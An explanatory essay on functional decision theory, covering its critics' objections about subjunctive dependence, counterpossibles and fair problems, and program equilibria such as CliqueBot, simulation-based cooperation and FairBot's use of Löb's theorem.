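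Levinstein and Soares rule out an arrow from the lesion to a functional agent's function. Given fixed inputs, the function has a fixed output, which a lesion can't alter any more than it can alter a sum. The lesion must therefore influence her behaviour by a route that bypasses the function, and Joyce's story doesn't specify one. In Levinstein and Soares's version, everyone is born with one of two programs. With probability y, one program shoots automatically and the other abstains automatically. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT advises. The lesion makes a person more likely to have the shooting program. FDT's advice affects only the cases with no automatic response, where the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so advising people to shoot adds 2 × (1 − y) to the average result.

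Joyce's percentages fit this version if y is 0.9, eight-ninths of the people with the lesion have the shooting program, and eight-ninths of the others have the abstaining one. But they fit only if FDT advises against shooting. If it advises shooting, 90% of people with the lesion and 20% of the others shoot. The average result rises from −4.0 to −3.8, although the people who shoot still average about −11. Levinstein and Soares attribute such losses to factors outside FDT's control. The example has the same defect as the smoking lesion, since the statistics that define the problem change when people follow the advice.

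In the button problem, the arrow runs from the function to the trait, while in the shooting problem the trait bypasses the function. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a note that the second model would also fit the button problem. On that model, a functional agent would press whenever psychopaths were rare enough (below 1% with the figures above), so her decision depends on the choice of graph.

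Their definition of psychopathy gives only a partial reason to draw the arrow. Psychopathy presumably consists in how a person would act in thousands of situations, and the functional agent intervenes on her output in only one of them. To conclude that she would be a psychopath, she has to assume either that this one act is enough or that her outputs in other situations would change along with it. It also matters how the button identifies psychopaths. If it calculates how each person would act, its result depends on her function. If it detects a gene that most psychopaths carry, the case is like that of eye colour.

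### Nationality, past conduct and a green box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* bases an objection on verdicts like the one about eye colour. A predictor can forecast an agent's choice without running anything like her algorithm. It might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or know how she behaved in the past. It might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. Most ways of predicting people are like this, and the predictor only has to do a little better than chance. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such forecasts as mere statistical correlations and recommends taking both boxes. It would therefore recommend taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory.

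MacAskill considers two replies that a defender of FDT could give. The first is that FDT requires only that the predictor run a *similar* algorithm, but a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality isn't running one. The second is that the prediction still depends subjunctively on the agent's decision. MacAskill responds that nobody can check this without an account of the hypotheticals involved, and that until someone supplies one, FDT is a "promissory note" rather than a decision theory. He adds that the obvious account gives absurd results. The closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 would have such different laws of nature that it might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

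Abram Demski accepts two-boxing in these cases, a response that MacAskill quotes and rejects. Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is only a sign of the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the agent's function. He sees no reason to take one box in the evidential kind. MacAskill thinks this abandons much of the case for FDT, because people who favour one box don't seem to care whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

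That may be true of people's intuitions, but the nationality example doesn't show it. As one reader commented, if the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an Englishman gets $1,000 if he takes both boxes and nothing if he takes one. EDT also recommends taking both, provided that he knows his nationality and the predictor's rule. The example challenges FDT only if the agent doesn't know which of her features the predictor uses. She might then know only that the predictor is usually right, and under FDT she would estimate the probability that the forecast depends on her function. With the usual prizes, even a small probability favours taking one box.

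Demski also suggests that dependence on nationality could be partial. Suppose a Scottish agent takes two boxes because of a fairy tale she read as a child, and 10% of Scots read the same tale. In the hypothetical where she takes one box, those 10% might do so as well. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, a rise in one-boxing from 45% to 55% would change the prediction, while a rise from 30% to 40% wouldn't. The suggestion extends FDT to predictors who use only statistics, because those statistics come from other people's decisions, perhaps made in the same way as the agent's. But it requires the agent to know why she chooses as she does and how many people share her reasons.

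Demski answers the charge that FDT is a promissory note by arguing that CDT also has to take its causal graph as given. He doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn than the structure FDT needs. For example, a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent.

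### From lesion to predictor

MacAskill's second objection is that no sharp line separates statistical regularities from predictions. He imagines a physical condition, S, that tends to incline the agent towards taking one box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. If S puts the money there by a purely physical process, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But suppose someone looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. MacAskill assumes that a functional theorist will now recommend one box, because someone is making a prediction, and he asks why it should matter that the influence passes through a person. The person's understanding of what she is doing could range from full to none, or S itself could gradually become more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere along either range, a tiny physical change would have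 to reverse FDT's advice.

Several of FDT's defenders reject the assumption about the person who looks at S. Vaniver, a MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replied to MacAskill that in the simplest graph S lies upstream of the agent's decision, so the money doesn't depend on the agent's decision function just because someone reads S. The blogger Heighn likewise objects in *the omnizoid heighn fdt debate 5* that the observer looks at the lesion, not the brain, but allows that we could suppose the observer can infer the agent's decision procedure from S.

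If an observer sees S, works out which function it gives people and calculates what that function returns, she has evaluated the function, and a functional agent should take one box. An observer who only follows a rule such as "S means one box" does not evaluate the function, but her forecast may still depend on it if she learned the rule by watching earlier people with S, and they were running the agent's function on similar inputs. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether any step in the process that determines the box's contents evaluates the function or records its output. Someone could pass on such a record without understanding it.

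Demski and Vaniver also argue that sudden switches are normal. A traveller choosing between two hotels will switch when one price passes the other, however slowly the prices change. CDT's advice can also switch suddenly. If a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent faces, a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse that advice.

The hotel example answers only part of the objection. The hotels are almost equally good at the point where the traveller switches, so a mistake there matters little. If dependence is all or nothing, a single step in MacAskill's series could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better, assuming a predictor who is 99% accurate. If dependence comes in degrees, the value of one-boxing instead rises gradually through the series, and the advice changes where the two options are worth the same. An agent who is unsure where the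 line falls gets a similar result by averaging over the possibilities. Treating dependence as a matter of degree still requires a measure of similarity, which FDT lacks.

### Choosing the source code

Some defenders of FDT have proposed a test that would at least sort the cases. They suggest that a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that no choice of source code for her could break. They regard decision theory as about which code an agent should run, not which act she should perform.

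The test gives sensible results in the simpler examples. A designer could write code that always takes both boxes and install it in a robot with brown eyes, so a correlation with eye colour fails the test. If the predictor simulates whatever code the designer writes, the prediction still matches the choice, so that correlation passes. In XOR blackmail, the designer's choice affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

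Supporters of the test thought it could also handle a predictor that never sees the agent's code but infers what it is like from her earlier choices. They thought Yudkowsky and Soares's definition left this predictor out because it requires two systems to compute the same function. A critic replied that the original definition already covers this case. For example, the predictor might watch the agent play 100 games and fill the box if she took one box in more than half of them. Her decision procedure produced those earlier choices, which caused the prediction. If the procedure returns "one box", it did so in the earlier games too, and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "two boxes", she gets $1,000. The critic knew of no problem that the new test could handle and the original definition couldn't.

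The critic also described how an agent could exploit this predictor over a long series of games by taking one box just over half the time. Box B will then always be full, and her average winnings will approach $1,000,500. She has to take both boxes in some games without changing what she did in others. Her function must therefore depend on the number of the game or her record so far, which makes each game a different input. A designer could also write code that takes one box a hundred times and both boxes the next time. The critic held that there is then no full dependence under either definition, while the test's author thought that only the new definition clearly gave this result. A predictor who uses past conduct, one of MacAskill's examples, thus gives a functional agent a reason to take one box only to the extent that her function treats the present game like the earlier ones.

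An agent in front of the boxes is already running some code, so it is unclear who is supposed to choose that code. If she does, her choice is the output of her existing code, which she would have had to choose earlier using still earlier code, and so on. One answer is that by taking one box, she settles that her code was already the kind that takes one box, without ever selecting the code itself. But an evidential theorist can say the same, so this answer removes what was distinctive about the test.

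The test also doesn't specify which machines a change of code applies to. If a designer alters only one of two exact twins, their choices can differ, and the test would classify the clearest example of subjunctive dependence as a mere correlation. If she alters both, their choices still match, but only because she has already decided that the two machines run one program.

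## A program that outputs the opposite, and what counts as the same function

Two machines can run the same decision function and never give the same output. Suppose an agent plays a game with a program that computes her decision function on her own input and then does the opposite, defecting if the function returns "cooperate" and cooperating if it returns "defect". The agent gets $1,000 if she cooperates, plus $1,000,000 if the program cooperates. She knows how the program works, and her act has no causal effect on it.

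| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A causal agent assigns some probability p to the program cooperating. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and defecting is worth p × $1,000,000, so she cooperates. The program defects, and she gets $1,000. A functional agent compares the top right cell with the bottom left one, because in her hypotheticals the program always does the opposite of what she does. She defects and gets $1,000,000. An evidential agent also defects, since her defecting would be evidence that the program had cooperated.

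Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent controls a program that always outputs the opposite of her choice as fully as she controls an exact twin. Control requires the other program's output to vary systematically with hers, but not to equal it. Equal outputs don't establish control either. For example, the two unrelated programs agree in 98% of games because both nearly always defect. If the reversing program sometimes copies her answer instead, she should still defect as long as it reverses more than 50.05% of the time.

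With the ordinary twin payoffs, the agent gets her $1,000 for defecting instead of cooperating. Against a reverser, a functional agent expects $0 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects, so she defects. A causal agent also defects, because she values defecting at $1,000 more whatever the program does. Both collect $1,001,000, which nobody can win against a twin. The theories disagree only when the act that earns the extra $1,000 also goes with losing the million. The game in the table is the twin dilemma with the agent's two acts renamed, so a causal theorist has no new reason to change her mind.

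The reverser raises a question about how FDT defines subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes this dependence in terms of several implementations of one function, which have identical results for logical reasons. The reverser's results are never identical to the agent's, but it fits the description because it computes her answer before reversing it. If a programmer streamlined the code so that the reversal happened throughout and no step contained the agent's own answer, the program would behave exactly as before, but it would no longer be obvious that it computes her function.

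### Calculators with reversed minus signs

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, so it runs a different algorithm. But people there might use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the calculator runs the same algorithm as an ordinary one and displays the result in a different notation.

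MacAskill thinks that no further fact determines whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, because which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs. He concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate even when a predictor simulates the agent, since she should take one box if we interpret the predictor as having run her algorithm and both boxes if we don't.

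A change of notation doesn't have this effect, because it changes our name for the function that a machine computes but not what the machine's behaviour depends on. In the game against the reverser, someone could swap the names of the program's outputs so that it counts as an exact twin that always matches the agent. But the column headings of the payoff table would have to change as well, because what earns the agent $1,000,000 is a physical event, whatever anyone calls it. Defecting would still go with $1,000,000 and cooperating with $1,000. Similarly, the foreign calculator's display varies with the sum on either reading of the minus sign.

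A reader who replied to MacAskill's post gave a similar answer. The two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, as if they used different numbering systems. If a simulation outputs "deux boites" where the agent outputs "two-box", she can compare the world with those outputs to the world where they output "une boite" and "one-box". The reader argued that this interpretation is not arbitrary, because the decision problem determines which differences matter. The agent and her simulation differ in weight, power consumption and probably speed, and those differences would matter if the payoffs depended on them.

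### Loose mappings

MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping pairs the system's physical states with the algorithm's states in the right order. Because so many mappings are possible, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. MacAskill supposes that a process underlying some part of the US economy happens to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. A functional agent who imagines giving a different output then has to imagine a different economy as well as a different prediction. The change in the economy could outweigh the money in the boxes, although it is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

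This worry is older than FDT. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine, if we can freely choose how to map the object's states to the machine's. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system implements a computation only if it would also have matched that computation in other circumstances. Suppose an agent deliberates in four stages and decides to cooperate, while a clock's hand passes four marks on the dial. We can pair the marks with the stages and claim that the clock deliberated. The clock fails Chalmers's test, though, because it would have moved the same way if the agent had faced payoffs that led her to defect.

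The test rules out most accidental implementations, but an economy that matched the agent's function on every input would pass. A functional theorist can't easily dismiss such a match as a coincidence, like two calculators both being pink, because Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the same sum determines what a human calculator displays and what an alien one displays, even if the alien one was built independently on the far side of the universe. If the calculators don't need a shared history, neither does the economy. It may be better to accept the result. A process that answered every decision problem as the agent does would be a strange kind of twin, and she would be wrong to ignore it. Such a perfect match is so unlikely that accepting this hardly weakens FDT. The theory still needs a rule for processes that match the agent on only a few inputs, or only under a contrived mapping.

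Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, agrees that a successful account should not make the economy depend on the agent's choice, and calls this problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He argues that FDT's defenders need facts about which computation a system is running, but so does anyone who thinks that suffering depends on the computations in a brain, and so does an agent who wonders which of several copies she is. He also points out that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, so they could treat these dependencies as subjective too, though he admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less. His argument about suffering should persuade people who hold a computational theory of mind, but a causal theorist who rejects that theory doesn't need it to choose between boxes.

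Some critics also object that FDT reverses the order of explanation. On their view, a machine's physical workings determine what it does, and what it does determines which function describes it. Brains, for example, didn't evolve to compute a mathematical function chosen in advance. The objection has less force for software. A programmer who writes code to square numbers starts from the function, which helps explain why the machine prints 49 when someone enters 7. Two computers loaded with the same decision program are more like the squaring machine than like brains.

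### Supposing that a function gives another answer

Even if everyone agreed on which machines run the agent's function, she would still have to suppose that it gives an output it can't give. She can't use ordinary conditional probability to work out what would follow. The probability that box B is full, given that her function returns "two boxes", is the probability of both divided by the probability that it returns "two boxes". If she is certain that it returns "one box", this is zero divided by zero.

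Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph in place of their undefined "true" operator. This avoids contradiction because the do operator sets a node's value whether or not that value is logically possible. However, whoever drew the arrows has already decided what would follow if the function had a different output. In the game against the reverser, the agent expects the program to cooperate when she defects because someone drew an arrow from her function to the program and attached the rule "do the opposite".

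They also mention that some functional theorists hope for a kind of conditional probability that works with false logical sentences. It would allow an evidential version of FDT without a graph, but they had no formal definition of it. They suggest that the task may be easier than developing a general theory of impossible suppositions, because an agent only needs to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if FDT had a different output. That is true of the predictors in their examples, but the economy case shows that it can be hard to limit what even this narrower question covers.

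A common way to evaluate a counterfactual is to look at the closest possible world in which the supposition holds. MacAskill extends this method to impossible worlds when he objects that a world with false arithmetic might contain no atoms. He reasons that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, and that one false result would either change all of mathematics or make every mathematical statement true.

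His objection implies, though he doesn't spell this out, that a theory built on this notion of closeness would give no guidance, because an agent would find that whatever she was already going to do is best. Suppose an agent facing a 99% accurate predictor is in fact going to take both boxes. Her hypothetical for two boxes is the ordinary world, where she can expect $11,000, while her hypothetical for one box contains no boxes and is worth nothing, so she takes both. An agent who is in fact going to take one box compares $990,000 with nothing and takes one.

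Yudkowsky and Soares intend the agent to imagine a different output while logical, mathematical and causal constraints are "otherwise respected". She keeps the arithmetic that makes atoms possible and gives up only what depends on her function. The word "otherwise" is the difficulty, because logical facts support one another and something has to determine which of them change with the output and which stay fixed.

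Demski says the difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. Evidential decision theory (EDT) runs into it when an agent can prove what she will do, because she then can't condition on doing anything else. He originally said the same of causal decision theory (CDT), arguing that physics is mathematics. He withdrew that argument after another reader objected that we can define what would happen if the state of a physical system suddenly changed, even though such a change would break physical law. He also reports limited progress from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It provides a kind of conditional for an agent who is uncertain about logic, but one closer in spirit to EDT than to FDT.

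### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Kocurek, a philosopher who favours CDT, is more optimistic, arguing in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem arises only for some agents and can be solved.

The phrase "the agent's decision function" can mean the particular function she runs (the *de re* reading) or whichever function she runs (the *de dicto* reading). The particular function could not have had a different output, but whichever function she runs could have, because she might have run a different one. In the same way, the number of planets could have been odd, because there might have been nine, even though the number eight could not have been odd. Yudkowsky and Soares use the *de re* reading, which makes it impossible for the function to have the different output they suppose. On the *de dicto* reading, the supposition is an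 ordinary contingent one.

Kocurek thinks that the *de dicto* reading suits most people, since they don't know which function they run. An agent has to make the impossible supposition only if she is certain that she would still be running the same function if its output were different. Few people are certain of this, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be. The problem therefore returns in the cases that FDT's developers most wanted to cover, since they designed it with artificial agents in mind.

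Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using another function while the predictor still forecasts her real one. The *de dicto* reading can avoid their objection when the predictor studies the agent. If she had run a different function, the predictor would have studied that one, and the forecast would have changed through ordinary causation. The reading does less well with a twin whose code someone else wrote independently, because the twin would still have run its own function if the agent had run a different one. Kocurek says the *de dicto* reading yields FDT's usual advice in Newcomb's problem and two other cases, none of which involves a twin.

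Kocurek surveys several existing accounts of how agents could reason when they can't avoid impossible suppositions. Some rank impossible worlds by similarity to ours. Others extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been different, which is close to what FDT does. Schwarz had worried that the results of all such proposals might not obey the rules of probability. If an agent supposes that a statement is both true and false, the statement and its negation each get probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

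Kocurek answers by distinguishing "not" as the agent uses it in her reasoning from "not" as the theorist uses it to state the rules. Under an impossible supposition, the agent in effect reinterprets her own words. Her sentence "A and not A" can then have probability 1, while the contradiction that the theorist would express with those words still has probability 0. This keeps the arithmetic consistent, but it doesn't determine which reinterpretation the agent should use. When she supposes that her function returns "defect", she could interpret the supposition so that the reversing program cooperates or so that it malfunctions, and both interpretations obey the rules of probability.

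Kocurek acknowledges that there are vastly many possible interpretations and that people somehow consider only a few reasonable ones. He suggests that artificial agents might learn, through ordinary machine learning, which graphs earn them the most in typical situations. This could work for games that recur often but would help little with an unfamiliar program. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, had earlier sketched an informal scheme, hoping someone would formalise it. Kocurek leaves open which account is best.

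### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines FDT more precisely. In an ordinary causal graph, each node represents an event or quantity, such as the agent's act or the money in box B. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each of these, called its mechanism, which determines how the first node responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule, which assigns an act to each thing she might observe.

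In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. CDT sets the act, which leaves the rule and the prediction as they were. FDT sets the rule:

FDT: choose the rule r that maximises E(V | do(Rule = r))

Setting the rule changes both the act and the prediction, so the functional agent takes one box. The formula doesn't condition on anything the agent has observed, a feature known as updatelessness.

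In the twin dilemma, the formula does not specify what setting an agent's rule changes. MacDermott and colleagues describe two agents with identical source code, which a computer compiles into a policy for each of them. Setting one agent's rule could mean changing the result of compilation on her machine alone. Her twin's policy then stays the same, because the shared code is only a common cause of both policies. It could also mean changing how the code compiles wherever anyone runs it, which also changes her twin's policy. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph drawn the first way physical and one drawn the second way logical. FDT uses the logical graph.

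| | What the agent does to the graph | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Sets the act in a physical graph | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless CDT** | Sets the rule in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | Sets the rule in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | Conditions on the rule | One box | Cooperate |

Choosing a rule instead of an act is therefore enough to get the million from a predictor, because the prediction depends causally on the agent's rule. Only the twin dilemma requires the logical graph. The same graph can represent the reversing program, with an arrow from the agent's rule to the opposite rule.

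The definition shows where FDT departs from CDT, but it still takes the logical graph as given. In principle, a causal agent could learn her graph from a randomised trial. An experimenter would find similar agents facing the same problem, assign each an act at random in a way no predictor could foresee, and record the results. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe a comparable procedure for FDT, even in principle, and that it would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. An experimenter could install altered code on every copy of an agent and see what changed, but she would first have to decide which machines were copies, and whether to include the streamlined reverser or a conveniently structured part of the economy.

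They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute. It evaluates a rule by how well agents who follow it tend to do, which an observer can learn without any experiment. They believe it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But updateless EDT has a weakness that follows from Demski's point about EDT. An agent who has read her source code and worked out which rule she follows gives every other rule a probability of zero, so she can't condition on any of them and must again suppose something impossible.

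### The game that punishes a match

The main argument for FDT is that its followers do better than followers of other theories, which depends on which problems are included in the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, because a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in some other problem. But they claim that FDT appears to be superior in all "fair" problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

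A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper describes a game that poses a problem for this definition. They call their functional agent Fiona and their causal agent Carl. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. Suppose, for example, that the copy presses a red or a blue button in a sealed room, and a player wins $1,000 by pressing the other colour. Fiona and her copy run the same function, so they always press the same colour and she wins nothing. Carl treats the copy's choice as fixed, guesses what it is and presses the other button, so he wins whenever he guesses correctly.

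The game seems to meet the informal definition. If the copy has pressed red, then blue wins and red loses for every player, however she decided. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes this a fair problem that FDT loses. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her result with Carl's in a different game, where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They admit that they don't know a principled, general way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

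One possible repair is to require that the rules of a fair problem never single out a particular agent. This would exclude the button game, which uses Fiona's copy for every player, but allow Newcomb's problem, where the predictor forecasts whoever is playing. But the sealed room could contain a machine that computes Fiona's function even though nobody built it as a copy of her. The rules would then mention only the machine, and Fiona would still lose. To call that game unfair, we would have to say what makes the machine a copy of her, which brings back the problem of deciding when two systems compute the same function.

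Fiona's defenders say that she lost because neither button could have won for her. Causal theorists say the same about a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000, because they think she had no way to get the million when she chose. Each side calls a loss bad luck when its own hypotheticals contain no better option, so the claim that FDT wins every fair problem can't decide between the theories unless someone defines fairness without relying on either set of hypotheticals.

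MacAskill calls the appeal to fair problems a weak argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares neither define fair problems nor explain why the class is interesting. He adds that the appeal begs the question even in the standard cases, since causal theorists hold that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. Demski agrees that the paper "dropped the ball" on this point. He proposes to judge agents in single-player games in which chance makes all the other moves, and to call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected utility before the game begins. He thinks such games can't represent unfair problems, so nobody needs to define fairness.

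In a game of this kind, the copy's button press would count as one of the player's own moves when Fiona plays, but as part of the surroundings when Carl plays. They would be playing different games, so Carl's winnings would no longer count against Fiona. But whoever designs the game must first decide which moves belong to the player, and a causal theorist would assign the copy's move to the surroundings in both games.

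## Programs that read each other's source code

A program can take the text of another program as input, just as it can take a number. So if the agent is a program, another program can read her code and respond to what that code would do, even if the two programs are otherwise unrelated. Whether she controls the response depends on how the other program uses her code.

### Four ways to respond to an agent

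Suppose the agent again plays the prisoner's dilemma with the twins' payoffs. She gets $1,000 if she defects, plus $1,000,000 if the other program cooperates.

The other program might wait for her to act and then copy her. Her act would then cause its act, so causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both take its response into account. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates under either theory.

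If the program instead simulates the agent beforehand and copies the result, it works like a predictor in Newcomb's problem that runs the agent's code. A causal agent treats the earlier result as fixed and defects, while a functional agent cooperates.

A program can also find out what she will do without running her code. It might search for a proof that she will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. A functional agent's output affects what the program does, because a sound method of proof can't establish that she cooperates if she defects. But if her code is so complicated that no proof of manageable length exists, the program defects whatever she does, and a functional agent should then defect too. In the AXRP podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan remarks that a program in a world of such provers should be easy to prove things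 about.

Finally, the program might ignore her code and always cooperate.

| What the other program does | Causal agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for her act and copies it | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Simulates her beforehand and copies the result | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperates only if it can prove that she will | Defects | Cooperates, if it could prove this |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Defects |

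### Defecting against a program that always cooperates

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program that always cooperates CooperateBot and one that always defects DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates whichever action a functional agent considers, so she would get $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. She defects, as a causal agent would. Under FDT, she cooperates with her twin because the twin's choice varies with hers, not to repay the twin for cooperating.

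Barasz and colleagues use the example of a person with a cold to answer readers who may find it harsh to exploit a program that cooperates with everyone. She would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and infecting people. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

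Caspar Oesterheld, the computer scientist whom Filan interviews, describes a situation in which exploiting CooperateBot would be a mistake. Suppose the other player tosses a coin to decide whether to submit CooperateBot or a checker, a program that cooperates if and only if the agent would cooperate with CooperateBot. If she defects against CooperateBot, she gains $1,000 half the time and loses $1,000,000 the other half, so cooperating with it leaves her $499,500 better off on average. A functional agent who knows about the coin toss cooperates even when she sees that her opponent is CooperateBot, because the same output of her decision procedure determines what the checker does. Oesterheld thinks such schemes are rare in practice. In a real tournament, he would expect most programs that always cooperate to come from people who hadn't understood the game, and he would try to exploit them.

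### Program equilibrium

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a solution to a two-stage game. Each player first submits a program. The programs then receive each other's source code and choose the players' acts. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

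Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets $1,000,000. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most $1,000, because CliqueBot defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it never is when the players choose their acts directly. Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

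Like programs that observe only their similarity, this method can support unequal outcomes. Oesterheld uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, with 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Two players could submit programs under which one always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, as long as both programs match the agreed code. The first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player has no reason to change her program, because any change makes the second player's program defect and leaves her with at most 1. Two copies of DefectBot are also in equilibrium.

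CliqueBot's cooperation breaks easily. If one player types an extra space, the codes no longer match and both programs defect. The same happens if the players write the same rule in different words, such as "if the codes are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players can agree on a text beforehand, but if they write their programs separately, they are unlikely to produce the same one. A player could add a list of acceptable codes, but Barasz and colleagues object that she would then have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, which they think the program should do itself.

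Cruder checks of an opponent's text work less well. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Programs that simulate each other

A player could avoid relying on the exact text of the opponent's code by submitting a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. It would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot, however their code was written. But when two such programs meet, the first starts a simulation of the second, which starts a simulation of the first, and so on. No simulation finishes, so neither program produces an answer.

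Logic alone doesn't determine what the programs will do. If each copies the other, they can consistently both cooperate or both defect. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of outputs is consistent. In *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge look for outputs that fit both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues point out that this approach is limited because there may be several solutions or none.

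Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem with a small change. With probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each new simulation has a probability ε of stopping at once and returning "cooperate". Eventually one does, and each simulation above it copies that answer until both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

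If ε is too large, an opponent can profit from the unconditional cooperation. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε. Cooperating would earn it 3, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 2/3. Occasional defection doesn't help either when ε is below 2/3, because an opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε), which rises with p.

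The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which studies language models in this kind of game, gives a lone defector 5 and leaves the other three payoffs the same. An opponent that always defects then gains only if ε exceeds 1/2, but one that defects occasionally gains once ε exceeds 1/3. With the twins' payoffs, which depend much more on the other player's cooperation, ε could be as high as 0.999.

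A small ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. Two copies need an average of 1/ε runs to reach an answer, or 100 runs if ε is 0.01. The method fails with three players because a program that simulates both opponents starts nearly two new simulations for every one that is running, so they multiply faster than they stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer fix this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving every simulation the same sequence of random numbers. Each simulation removes the first number and passes the rest to the simulations it starts. All the simulations therefore stop at the same depth, when they reach the first number below ε.

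### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot uses proof instead of simulation. It reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system, that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

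Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Slepnev's proof rests on a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in arithmetic, then S is true" only if it can also prove S itself.

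Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
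3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the text of the two programs and basic facts about proofs. Arithmetic can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "A and B".
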